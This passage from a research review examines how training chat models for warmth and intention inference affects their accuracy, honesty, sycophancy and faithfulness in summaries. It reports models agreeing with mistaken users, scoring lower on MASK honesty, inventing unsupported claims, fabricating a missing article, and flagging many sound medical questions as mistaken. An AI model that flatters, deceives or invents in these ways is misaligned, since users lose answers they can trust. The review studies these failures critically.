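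Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the tasks it is tested on. The training loss in supervised fine-tuning depends only on the example replies, so it does nothing to preserve the model's other abilities. ShareGPT contains long, multi-turn conversations, whereas most of the tests use single questions with short answers. Training on ShareGPT could therefore make a model better at long conversations and worse at short answers, whatever the tone of the examples.

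This explanation doesn't fit every result. Qwen's honesty score roughly doubled after the same training, from 0.31 to 0.63. On TriviaQA, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen each lost 0.04 more than the versions with the original tone. This might be a small effect of warmth, but with 500 questions it could also be chance. Llama's maths score is a poor measure of how much mathematical ability the model lost in training, because it changes so much with the prompt. In a separate experiment without any training, telling the model to be warm raised the score from 0.39 to 0.65, probably because the detailed instructions helped it organise its answers.

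### Two controls that disagree

Both teams trained models on ShareGPT without adding warmth. The performance of Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models declined little, but that of Shi and colleagues' models with the original tone often declined. If fine-tuning on these conversations is harmful in general, the cold models should have declined too.

One possible reason is that smaller models forget more when developers fine-tune them. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on models with at least 32 billion parameters, while Shi and colleagues used models of about 8 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model of that size that Ibrahim and colleagues trained, was also their only model to lose general knowledge after warmth training.

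The amount of training also differed. Ibrahim and colleagues trained on 1,617 conversations twice, while Shi and colleagues trained on 15,870 once, which is nearly five times as many even counting the repeats. Shi and colleagues also used twice the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) that Ibrahim and colleagues used for the four models they trained themselves.

The two controls differ in content as well. Cold replies are direct and concise, much like the answers that factual tests look for, so practising them may have offset some of the damage. In the other control, the models learned from ChatGPT's original replies, which probably included some mistakes that a later rewrite would have removed. (GPT-4o complicates matters further, because Ibrahim and colleagues had to train its cold version at a lower learning rate than its warm one to keep it stable.)

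Given these differences, both teams could be right about their own models. Fine-tuning may do general damage to small models, while the warmth of the examples may matter more in larger ones. Researchers could test this by training the larger models on the original replies and the smaller ones on cold rewrites, with the same settings throughout.

### Warmth with the data held fixed

Some of Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that warmth still does harm. Scores fell in an experiment where they changed only the instructions and didn't fine-tune the models, so a shift in the training data can't explain the loss. Compared with instructions to be concise and accurate, Ibrahim and colleagues' warm instructions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.74 to 0.58 on TruthfulQA and from 0.55 to 0.43 on MedQA. GPT-4o-mini dropped from 0.73 to 0.62 on TriviaQA, though part of this may be due to paraphrasing,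 since the test accepts only exact matches. Ibrahim and colleagues had also found that warm instructions could reduce accuracy, but by less than training did.

Some of the loss may instead come from dropping the reminder to be accurate. When Shi and colleagues told Llama and GPT-4o-mini to put accuracy first and be warm where appropriate, both scored higher on TruthfulQA (0.80 and 0.85, respectively) than they had with the plain instructions. These models could evidently be friendly without being less truthful, as long as they were told that accuracy mattered more.

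The researchers also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples, with prompts chosen to resemble the tests. In one version, GPT-4o answered every prompt in a warm tone. In the other, called adaptive, it matched its tone to the subject, such as direct for maths, firm for users' mistakes and warm for emotional support.

Warm training on these examples did far less damage. The largest loss on maths, TruthfulQA or TriviaQA was 0.04, compared with 0.23 for warm training on ShareGPT. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence for distribution shift, and point out that the improvement came despite using less data. However, a model that sees fewer examples has less opportunity to forget, so the smaller dataset may partly explain the smaller loss. A fairer comparison would use samples of equal size from both datasets.

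Honesty was the exception, because warm training lowered the MASK score in all three models:

| Model | Before training | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

This dataset had no version with a neutral tone throughout, so these figures can't show how much of the fall was due to warmth. But the warm and adaptive models were trained on answers GPT-4o wrote to the same prompts, and the warm models were less honest in every case. The warm ShareGPT models also scored between 0.03 and 0.28 lower than the adaptive ones. Distribution shift doesn't easily explain six results in the same direction when the prompts were identical. The answers may have differed in more than tone, since GPT-4o might agree with a mistaken user when asked to be warm and correct the user when asked to be firm. The fault would then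 be in the training examples, but the instruction to be warm would have caused it.

The harm from warmth therefore seems to depend on what a test measures. On the closely matched data, the warm models did at least as well as the adaptive ones on TruthfulQA, so they had kept their factual knowledge. But they were more likely to contradict their own beliefs when prompted to.

### Distress and the unspoken need

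A model can also answer badly because it has misjudged what the user needs. Shi and colleagues put sentences expressing sadness, anger, happiness or desperation before or after ordinary test questions. Base Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 0.43 to 0.29, partly because it sometimes offered crisis support instead of answering. The emotional sentences also made the models more honest on MASK in all six set-ups, which counts against the idea that distress generally makes models tell people what they want to hear.

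In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a model to recognise what users need, and this comes closer to intention modelling than anything else in the dispute. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each prompt, the model received a description of a person and their situation along with what the person had said. It wrote a short analysis of how they felt, and then a reply. Another language model scored three things:

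- whether the analysis captured the person's own point of view
- whether the reply was warm and well expressed
- whether the reply addressed the person's unspoken need.

The main reward was the harmonic mean of these scores, which penalises a low score more than an ordinary average does. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reply that scored 1 for warmth, 1 for addressing the need and 0.25 for the analysis would get 3 / (1 + 1 + 4), or 0.5, where an ordinary average would give 0.75. The model therefore couldn't get a high reward by being warm to someone it had misunderstood.

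After training, its empathy rating on questions about mental health rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its TriviaQA score fell from 0.35 to 0.29 and its MASK honesty score from 0.26 to 0.20, while its TruthfulQA and maths scores didn't change. This fits the conflict view, but one run of one model is weak evidence, and the fall on MASK was only about eight of 125 prompts. The training prompts were all emotional conversations, which are very different from trivia questions, and the researchers didn't train a comparison model on the same prompts with a different reward. The reward also included a score for accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers to check against, so it may have missed convincing errors, as human raters do.

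### Sycophancy at each stage of training

If examples can teach a model to agree with people, it may be sycophantic before preference training starts. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. None of the models had a training stage devoted to inferring intentions.

The researchers used three tests. In SycEval, a user disputes the model's answer to a maths or medical question, and the score is how often the model gives up a correct answer for a wrong one. In the second, which I'll call the opinion test, a user describes their views and asks a question about philosophy, politics or language research. A model that ignored those views would agree about half the time. ELEPHANT uses requests for advice and statements with questionable assumptions. It measures how often the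 model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy:

| Test | Model | Initial training | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
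| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning alone, every model scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This fits the earlier finding that Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began.

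OLMo 3 is the main exception. Preference training made it more sycophantic on all three tests, and its agreement with users' opinions rose by another 11.7 points in a final stage of reinforcement learning. That stage based its rewards on things a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct, so agreement can increase even when training rewards checkable answers. Tülu 3's agreement with users' opinions also rose by 7.2 points during preference training.

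The 92% figure understates the importance of later training on the opinion test, where 50% agreement is neutral. If we count only agreement above 50%, supervised fine-tuning accounts for 83% of the excess in Tülu 3 after preference training and only 68% in the final version of OLMo 3.

Of the three tests, only SycEval has right and wrong answers. On this test, the models were most sycophantic before any fine-tuning, and supervised fine-tuning reduced their sycophancy scores. However, the models also produced more garbled replies before fine-tuning, which makes the two stages hard to compare. SmolLM3 had an extra stage between these two. It scored only 24.5% after that stage, and supervised fine-tuning then more than doubled its score to 53.4%. Supervised examples can therefore make a model abandon correct answers, but these results show this clearly only for SmolLM3.

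### Tracing agreement to the examples

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They took 450 questions from the opinion test and recorded a model's internal activity when it gave the answer that agreed with the user, and when it gave one that didn't. The average difference gives a direction in the space of possible activity:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*a*(*pᵢ*, *cᵢ*⁺) − *a*(*pᵢ*, *cᵢ*⁻)].

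Here *N* is 450, *pᵢ* is a question, *cᵢ*⁺ and *cᵢ*⁻ are the agreeing and disagreeing answers, and *a* is the model's activity at the answer, written as a list of numbers. The researchers then measured how far each dataset moved that activity in this direction.

To check that the direction was related to sycophancy, the researchers pushed the models along it and had a judge rate their replies to misguided users from 0 to 100. The rating rose from 23.0 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 for OLMo 3. Pushing OLMo 3 in the opposite direction did lower its rating, to 16.2.

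On average, supervised examples and preference data scored about the same for SmolLM3, while supervised examples scored higher for Tülu 3 and preference data scored higher for OLMo 3. But supervised fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples, and each model's four highest-scoring datasets came from that stage. Yang and colleagues conclude that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during supervised fine-tuning.

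Counting exposure this way probably understates the effect of preference training, because for DPO the gap between the preferred and rejected replies' scores matters more than their average. In all three models' data, the preferred replies scored higher on average than the rejected ones, so the training favoured the sycophantic direction. This direction may capture something broader than agreement, since many of the highest-scoring examples described fictional people or used cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad".

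Other language models, already trained on people's preferences, wrote many of the supervised examples. If one chatbot learned to flatter users because raters liked flattery, and another developer used its replies as examples, supervised fine-tuning would teach the second model to flatter too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Bad examples would be the immediate cause, but they would be bad because of the goal used to train the earlier model.

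### Unsupported claims in the examples

The case for blaming the data is stronger for faithfulness. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) had people check the replies in standard datasets of document-based conversations. More than 60% of the replies contained hallucinations, meaning claims that the document didn't support. A model trained to imitate such replies learns to make things up, whether or not it understands the user.

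They also found that models trained on this data amplified the problem, possibly because of how a model chooses its words. Suppose that 60% of the example replies to a certain kind of question include an invented personal detail, and the model learns this proportion exactly. If it then always gives the most likely kind of reply, it will invent a detail every time.

The FaithDial experiment supports this explanation. T5 made less than half as many unsupported claims after training on the edited conversations, and the edits had also made the replies more responsive. If responsiveness itself caused unsupported claims, the edits should have reduced them less or not at all.

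Clean examples didn't solve the problem completely, however. Unsupported claims were still roughly four times as common in the model's responses as in its training examples. Something else must also contribute, perhaps tendencies T5 acquired in its initial training.

### Separating the goal from the data

To find out whether the goal or the data is responsible, researchers would have to vary them independently. Suppose a hotel's chatbot answers questions from the hotel's web page, and a guest writes, "We land at midnight with a baby. Can we still check in?" Annotators could write four replies:

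- **Literal and supported:** "Yes, reception is open all night."
- **Literal with an unsupported claim:** "Yes, reception is open all night, and there's no charge for arriving late."
- **Responsive and supported:** "Yes, reception is open all night, and you can book a cot for your room."
- **Responsive with an unsupported claim:** "Yes, reception is open all night, and we'll put a free cot in your room."

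The web page mentions the opening hours and the cots, but no prices. The researchers would do this for thousands of questions, keep the replies to similar lengths, and train a separate copy of the same model on each kind. They would then count unsupported claims in its answers to new questions. The results might look like this (with invented figures):

| Training replies | Supported | With unsupported claims |
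|---|---|---|
| Literal | 10% | 25% |
| Responsive | 10% | 32% |

In this case, learning to respond to implied needs would not raise the rate of unsupported claims when the training replies were supported, but would raise it by 7 percentage points when they weren't. The data would be the main cause of the loss, and the goal would worsen the effect of bad data. If the responsive model had instead made unsupported claims 17% of the time after training on supported replies, the goal would reduce factuality even with good data.

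To help measure the effect of distribution shift, the researchers could train a fifth copy on the original model's own replies to the same questions. This would train it on the same task without teaching it a new way to answer. If all five copies did equally badly on general knowledge, the fine-tuning itself would be the likely cause.

The researchers would also have to confirm that the responsive models had learned to infer needs that weren't in their training data. A model that had only learned to mention cots could stay accurate, but its accuracy wouldn't be evidence about intention modelling. They would also need to repeat the experiment with models of different sizes, because the small and large models behaved differently after training on ShareGPT.

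Writing the supported replies would take the most work, because someone would have to check every claim against the source, as the FaithDial workers did.

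## When an inferred meaning counts as an invented one

Anyone who checks a claim against its source has to decide what counts as support. A strict entailment test rejects even correct implicatures. For example, if Barb said only that she had to work, the test would reject a report that she isn't going to Paul's party.

A model that gets better at understanding people could therefore score much lower on faithfulness while inventing only slightly more. In a hypothetical example, a model makes 100 claims about some conversations, of which 95 repeat what people said and 5 are made up. After training on implicature, it makes another 100, of which 77 repeat what people said, 15 correctly report what they implied, and 8 are made up. Faithfulness falls from 95% to 77% on a strict test, which accepts only what people said, and from 95% to 92% on a test that also accepts correct implicatures. So 15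 points of the 18-point drop come from the strict test rejecting correct implicatures, and the other 3 come from the additional made-up claims.

Nobody has measured this split for a chatbot trained to infer intentions. The relevant studies compare finished models or examine the tools researchers use to score them.

### What entailment models miss

Researchers often automate the strict test with natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes two texts and classifies the first as entailing the second, contradicting it or doing neither. To score a summary, researchers give the model the dialogue as the first text and a claim from the summary as the second.

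Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, tested how such models handle implied meanings. In one of their examples, Diane asks Sophie whether she would like to go to a party and Sophie responds "I am too tired." The claim that Sophie says she is tired is an explicit entailment. The claim that she would prefer not to go is an implied one, because the reader has to take a further step. The researchers trained the same language model, T5-XXL, on each of four standard NLI datasets and measured how many entailments of each kind it recognised:

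| Training dataset | Explicit | Implied |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 94.3% | 50.0% |
| MNLI | 96.5% | 52.8% |
| WANLI | 90.5% | 52.5% |
| ANLI | 98.3% | 71.4% |

The likely reason is that the models had seen few implied entailments. The researchers estimate that these make up less than 10% of the entailments in the first three datasets and about 16% in ANLI.

Nearly half of Havaldar and colleagues' own examples came from Circa, the collection of indirect answers that Sravanthi and colleagues used to teach models implicature. Training on Circa therefore teaches a model to draw the kind of inference that most of these NLI models miss about half the time.

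Havaldar and colleagues propose that NLI models should accept implied entailments but label them separately from explicit ones. A version of T5-XXL trained on their data could distinguish the two 97.3% of the time. Separate labels seem better than a single pass or fail, since a reader who wants only what people said can ignore the implied entailments. But they don't settle which inferences should be accepted. In another example, a shopper who forgot his bag tells the cashier that he needs to buy one, and the dataset labels "the shop has no free bags" as entailed. He might have wanted a stronger bag than the free ones. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, argue that some summaries are neither clearly faithful nor clearly unfaithful, and they add an "ambiguous" category for these.

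### Johnny and the kindergarten

*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) found that inferences of this kind became a much larger share of errors as models improved. The researchers had GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller open model, summarise everyday conversations from SAMSum, a set of messenger chats that linguists made up, and DialogSum, a set of spoken dialogues. Two fact-checkers with a background in linguistics marked every part of a summary that misrepresented the dialogue or lacked support in it. One of the researchers, also a linguist, then sorted the errors by type.

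In one chat, Greg asks Betsy to pick Johnny up from kindergarten because he has to work late, but she is working late too and reminds him that Tuesdays are his days. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". Most readers would assume the same, but nobody in the chat says it, and Johnny could be a grandson or a nephew. The researchers named this type of error circumstantial inference. They explain it by Grice's maxim of Quantity, since Greg and Betsy both know how Johnny is related to them and so have no reason to say it.

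Finding out that Johnny really is their son wouldn't make the summary faithful, since the chat still wouldn't say so.

About 38% of the errors in GPT-4's and Alpaca's summaries were circumstantial inferences, compared with 1% for BART, an older model fine-tuned to write summaries. More than half of BART's errors were logical mistakes, such as a wrong verb or a wrong negation, compared with 17% for GPT-4 and Alpaca. GPT-4 still had the lowest error rate of any model in the comparison, with errors in about 23% of its summaries. If 38% of GPT-4's own errors were circumstantial inferences, and each faulty summary contained only one error, then not counting circumstantial inferences as errors would reduce its rate from 23% to about 14%.

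The 1% for BART is less certain than it looks, because it relies on errors that other teams had marked for earlier studies. One of these, *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), found factual errors in 36% to 50% of the summaries that four BART-based models wrote for SAMSum, and in about 17% of those written by people. The earlier annotators may have let small assumptions about families pass. Ferracane and colleagues told their own annotators to ignore common knowledge and logical inferences, leaving them to decide which inferences were logical and which were unsupported.

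Some circumstantial inferences are also much weaker than others. In another chat, Peyton has been asking Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron replies "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary calls Peyton Cameron's daughter. The video game suggests a child, but Peyton could as easily be a son. "Honey" doesn't show that Peyton is a daughter either, since Greg also calls Betsy "honey", and she is evidently his partner.

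### How newer models do

GPT-4 and Alpaca are now very old models. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,800 conversations in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, split each summary into small claims and checked each against the conversation. Its instructions were to accept anything that the conversation stated or that "can be inferred" from it, which is a looser standard than strict entailment.

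The conversation supported 96.4% of the claims that OpenAI's GPT-5 made. Most models did worst on everyday conversations, where GPT-5 scored 93.1%, compared with 96.5% on medical consultations and 98.2% on meetings. This may be because friends and relatives leave more unsaid than colleagues in a meeting. The everyday conversations came from SAMSum and DialogSum, the same datasets that Ferracane and colleagues used. Zhou and colleagues didn't sort the errors by type, so their results don't show how many were circumstantial inferences.

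One study counted claims and the other counted summaries, so the 93.1% figure doesn't show a large improvement on GPT-4. If a short summary makes 12 claims, each with a 93.1% chance of being supported, and the errors are independent, 58% of such summaries will contain at least one unsupported claim. Real errors probably cluster in difficult conversations, so the true figure would be lower.

Summaries written by people scored 81.6%, lower than those of all 28 models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that many of these summaries are too compressed or follow the habits of a particular dataset. Some contain plain mistakes, as Wang and colleagues had found. People may also report what they take the speakers to mean, and the automatic judge may have rejected some of these reports even though it was told to accept inferences.

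### One remark under three standards

Suppose Nadia offers Tom a slice of cake and he replies "I've got to watch my sugar." A model could summarise this in several ways, and whether each one passes depends on the standard:

| Summary | Strict entailment | What a reasonable hearer would conclude | Inferences marked as such |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tom said he had to watch his sugar." | Passes | Passes | Passes |
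| "Tom turned down the cake." | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| "Tom said he had to watch his sugar, so he probably didn't want the cake." | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| "Tom has diabetes." | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The two middle summaries fail under strict entailment, although both report what Tom meant. They pass under the second standard, but the diagnosis still fails because Tom might be on a diet or have just been to the dentist. Under the third standard, the summary must distinguish what Tom said from what the model inferred.

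A marked inference can still be a bad one. "Tom may have diabetes" is marked and strictly true, but a model allowed to add "may" to any guess would fill its summaries with speculation. So the third standard must also require the evidence to make the guess likely enough to mention.

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard close to the first. In one example, someone asks an assistant for a steak recipe, and the summary adds that this was "probably because they were hungry". The paper counts this addition as an error despite the "probably". By its standard, 70.3% of 192 summaries written by a Llama model contained at least one hallucination, a category that also includes reporting remarks in the wrong order. The standard is reasonable for a reader who wants only a record of the conversation, but too strict for Nadia's husband, who wants to know whether to save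 Tom a slice.

The right standard also depends on what happens if the inference is wrong. Ferracane and colleagues point out that inferring diabetes from a patient's talk about blood sugar is more serious than guessing how two people are related. Suppose a correct inference gives the reader 1 unit of benefit. In a summary of small talk, a wrong one might do 1 unit of harm, so the inference is worth including if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong diagnosis in a medical record does 50 units of harm, the threshold rises to 98%.

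Nadia can ask Tom what he meant, but a doctor who reads "has diabetes" in a record two years later will probably take it as an established diagnosis and may copy it into the next record. Medical summaries also contain many claims. Zhou and colleagues print one with 56 separate claims, and at GPT-5's average rate of unsupported claims for medical consultations, a summary that long would contain about two.

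Even repeating what someone said can be risky in a medical record if the record doesn't say who said it. The difference between "The patient has stopped taking her tablets" and "The patient says she has stopped taking her tablets" could matter to a pharmacist. Ramnath and colleagues treat the first form as a separate type of error and found it in 20.8% of summaries. They consider it acceptable when little is at stake, but a problem in settings such as a conversation between a bank and its client.

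### Detecting unsupported inferences automatically

People can't check every summary by hand, so developers need software that separates sound inferences from inventions. Researchers usually score these detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good items a detector passes and the share of bad ones it catches, so guessing scores 50%.

Ferracane and colleagues tried four established detectors on GPT-4's and Alpaca's summaries, and all scored between 40% and 50%. Asking ChatGPT directly whether a summary was consistent worked better, but it scored 73.0% on the older models' summaries and only 60.3% on those from the two language models. The best method had two steps:

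1. ChatGPT looked for each type of error with a separate prompt, including one for circumstantial inference.
2. It then rated how well the dialogue supported each suspicious phrase, from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted anything below 5 as an error.

This raised the score on the language models' summaries to 70.3%. The method was still poor at finding the exact words at fault, with an F1 of 33.2 out of 100.

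The problem persists in newer models. In tests by Ramnath and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 73% at spotting added explanations like the one about hunger. With the researchers' full list of errors, they scored 67% and 68% on hallucinations overall. They did little better than chance on changes of meaning, and the researchers suspect that the models are less likely than the annotators to count such changes as errors.

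DeepSeek-V3.2 did better as the judge in Zhou and colleagues' study, scoring 87.1% against human labels. Its task was easier because it checked one small claim at a time under a standard that allowed inferences.

A detector's mistakes would do more harm if a developer used it to train a summarizer. If an NLI model misses half of all implied entailments, a summary that quotes Tom is more likely to pass than one that reports what he meant. A summarizer rewarded for passing would learn to quote, and its faithfulness score would rise while its summaries became less useful to readers who missed the conversation.

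### Accurate answers to the wrong request

A reply can also contain nothing false and still fail the user. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) calls this intent hallucination, where a response drops part of the user's request or answers a part the user never made. Its benchmark, FaithQA, has 20,068 problems. About 5,000 test for omission by asking for lists of facts, stories or poems that meet several requirements. The other 15,000 or so test for misinterpretation by asking the model to work with several texts, one of which the researchers have removed. A good response points out that the text is missing. In the paper's simplest example, a user asks GPT-4o to summarise an article but doesn't include the article, and GPT-4o makes one up and summarises it.

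To score a response, a language model first breaks the request into constraints and sorts them into three groups. Mandatory constraints cover the subject, action, time and place. Important ones cover quantities and qualifiers, and optional ones cover anything else, such as exclusions. The model then checks each constraint, and the score is

*CS* = 10 × (Σ α_g *s*_g) / (Σ α_g *n*_g).

Here *n*_g is the number of constraints in group *g*, *s*_g is the number of those that the response satisfies, and α_g is the group's weight. Each sum runs over the three groups.

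One FaithQA problem asks for three European explorers who had sailed round the world by the end of the 17th century, excluding anyone born in England or Portugal. If a model answered with Francis Drake, Thomas Cavendish and William Dampier, a fact-checker would find nothing wrong, since all three were Europeans who sailed round the world before 1700. But all three were born in England, so the user can't use any of them.

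The scoring method also handles this answer poorly. The request has three mandatory constraints (European explorers, circumnavigation and the date), one important one (three names) and one optional one (the exclusion). The answer misses only the exclusion, so if the weights are 3, 2 and 1, it earns 11 of 12 points and scores 9.2 out of 10. Hao and colleagues describe scores of 9 or more as strong adherence. With equal weights, the answer would score 8. Their other measure, the share of responses that score a full 10, is more useful because it would count this answer as a failure.

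On that measure, GPT-4o succeeded on 49% of the factual lists but only 6% to 12% of the problems with a missing text. The best results were 57% on the lists and 29% on any type of missing-text problem. All the models date from 2024 and none was a reasoning model, so current ones may do much better.

Depending on the topic and difficulty, 30% to 64% of GPT-4o's faulty lists and 84% to 98% of Llama 3 8B's contained no factual errors. In all 12 comparisons between a larger and a smaller model from the same family, the larger model's faulty lists more often contained factual errors, so a fact-checker would catch a larger share of them. These figures suggest that fact-checking works better on larger models, although Hao and colleagues conclude the opposite.

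The scores came much closer to human grades than a language model's overall rating did, with a mean squared error of 0.50 compared with 4.72. However, the human graders also checked each constraint in turn, so some of this agreement came from using the same method. FaithQA tests only requirements that the user states, so a model could do well on it and still fail to infer an unstated meaning, such as what Tom meant about the cake.

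Some of the failures show again that labelling isn't enough. When asked for Spanish explorers who had circumnavigated the globe, GPT-4o named Magellan and mentioned that he was born in Portugal. The paper treats this answer as factually accurate, although Magellan died before the voyage ended. Other models labelled a missing article as hypothetical and then analysed it. This is more honest than passing it off as real, but the user still doesn't get an analysis of her article.

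### The losses that remain

Some apparent trade-offs come from the choice of metric. A strict test penalises "Tom turned down the cake" even though it correctly reports an implicature, and also penalises the hedged version, which marks what is uncertain. Counting faulty summaries rather than faulty claims also disadvantages fuller summaries, since each extra claim is another chance to make a mistake.

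Other losses of faithfulness would remain under any reasonable standard, including these three. Peyton's chat doesn't indicate that Peyton is a girl, and an empty prompt gives no information about what the missing article says. A model that fills such gaps to be helpful has become less faithful.

Zhou and colleagues also found that two reasoning models were more useful but slightly less faithful than their ordinary counterparts. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B covered 68.9% of the key facts in a conversation, compared with 59.8% for the ordinary version, but the share of its claims that the conversation supported fell from 95.3% to 93.9%. DeepSeek's reasoning model covered 71.7%, compared with 60.1%, and its faithfulness was half a percentage point lower. Strict entailment can't easily explain these losses, because the judge was free to accept inferences. However, the judge may have wrongly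 rejected some sound inferences, and reasoning isn't the same as intention modelling.

To tell whether a model trained to infer intentions has become less faithful or only scores lower on a strict test, researchers could have people sort every claim it makes, before and after training, as stated in the source, implied by it, or invented. If only the implied group grew, at the expense of the stated one, the lower score would come from the metric. Growth in the invented group would mean the model had become less faithful.

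## When the user's beliefs change the model's answer

To infer what a user believes, a model has to represent the belief, and the danger is that it then answers as if the belief were true. Suppose the chatbot tells the user that Sunday's last ferry leaves at 18:30. It might have done so for any of these reasons:

- It didn't notice that her question assumes a Sunday ferry.
- It noticed, but answered the question she asked.
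- It treated her assumption as evidence that a ferry now runs on Sundays.

A model can give the same reply to a user's mistake for different reasons, and each needs a different remedy. If the model missed the mistake, pointing it out would fix the reply, but that wouldn't help if the model habitually answers whatever users ask. If it gives the user's word too much weight, developers have to make it rely less on what users say without making it ignore those who are right.

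Researchers have mostly studied this in finished models not trained specifically to infer intentions. Their results show how models handle users' beliefs, but give only indirect evidence of what training them to infer intentions would do.

### Reporting a belief without judging it

One way to test whether a model separates beliefs from facts is to ask it only about the belief. In an example from *Belief in the Machine* (2024), a user says they believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, then asks whether they believe it. The answer is yes, whatever the medical facts, but GPT-4o answered that this could not be determined. GPT-4o could confirm false beliefs when they belonged to someone else.

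Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, put questions of this kind to 10 open models, using 1,000 statements, half of them false, and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", the models confirmed true beliefs 28 percentage points more often than false ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain". It reversed with "I seriously doubt", where the models confirmed 69.1% of doubts about false statements but only 54.4% of doubts about true ones.

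The reversal makes sense if the models were checking the claim instead of reporting the belief. If a user seriously doubts that the Earth goes round the Sun and asks whether she doubts it, a model that is checking the astronomy will be inclined to say no. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 42.9% mainly checked the facts. On false claims, these cases led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. For four expressions such as "I believe" and "I think", telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%. (An earlier version of the study, *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, tested nine models and reported a rise from 51% to 88%.)

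So the models could keep track of a false belief, but when asked about it they often responded with the fact instead. This error is the opposite of sycophancy. Training a model to stop checking facts would improve its score on this test but make it less helpful to the ferry user, who needs it to both recognise her belief and check it.

### Missing the assumption

*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies patients' questions based on false assumptions. The researchers collected 994 myths about cancer and had a language model write patient questions that assumed they were true. A model then answered each question, and the researchers kept those where the answer failed to recognise the false assumption. They did this separately with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cancer physicians reviewed 888 of the questions and approved 585.

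In one example, a 70-year-old woman has advanced lymphoma, and her companions have told her that there will be no treatment. Her child asks what to expect. A typical model reply describes palliative care, although doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it.

None of the 17 models fully corrected more than 43% of the false assumptions. GPT-5 corrected 42.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet 40.0%. These rates would probably be higher on ordinary patients' questions, since the researchers chose questions that earlier models got wrong. Nobody appears to have published scores for newer models on this test.

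Lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain most of the failures, because a different prompt greatly reduced them. The researchers used GEPA, an automatic method for improving prompts, to write a warning to look out for false assumptions. They also tried a set-up in which several copies of GPT-4o discuss a case as if they were medical staff, with and without an extra copy that watches for false assumptions. To measure over-correction, they used 150 questions that physicians had found to contain no false assumption:

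| Set-up | False assumptions corrected | Sound questions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4o with optimised warning | 68% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with optimised warning | 88% | 32% |
| GPT-4o group | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-4o group with a monitor | 81% | 65% |

The paper's summary combines results from two models when it reports that the warning raised the correction rate to 80% but caused 41% of sound questions to be wrongly flagged. The 80% is Gemini's rate according to the text, though the table gives 88%, and the 41% is GPT-4o's. The warning also lowered scores on five other medical tests by about 10% in relative terms.

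The 150 sound questions were unusually likely to be flagged, because a model had written them with the aim of including a false assumption. A chatbot should wrongly flag fewer ordinary questions. But sound questions are also much more common, so even a low error rate would matter. Suppose a quarter of 1,000 questions contain a false assumption, about the share Yu and colleagues found on Reddit. At the rates in the table, Gemini without the warning would correct 103 of them and wrongly flag 30 sound questions. With the warning, it would correct 220 and wrongly flag 240. If only 5% contained a false assumption, Gemini with the warning would correct 44 and wrongly flag 304.

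### Correcting the mistake and answering anyway

A model can also spot a mistake and still give advice that depends on it. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Pu and colleagues, 2026) collects over 1,100 real questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients. In each case, the clinician corrected an assumption and answered a different question from the one asked.

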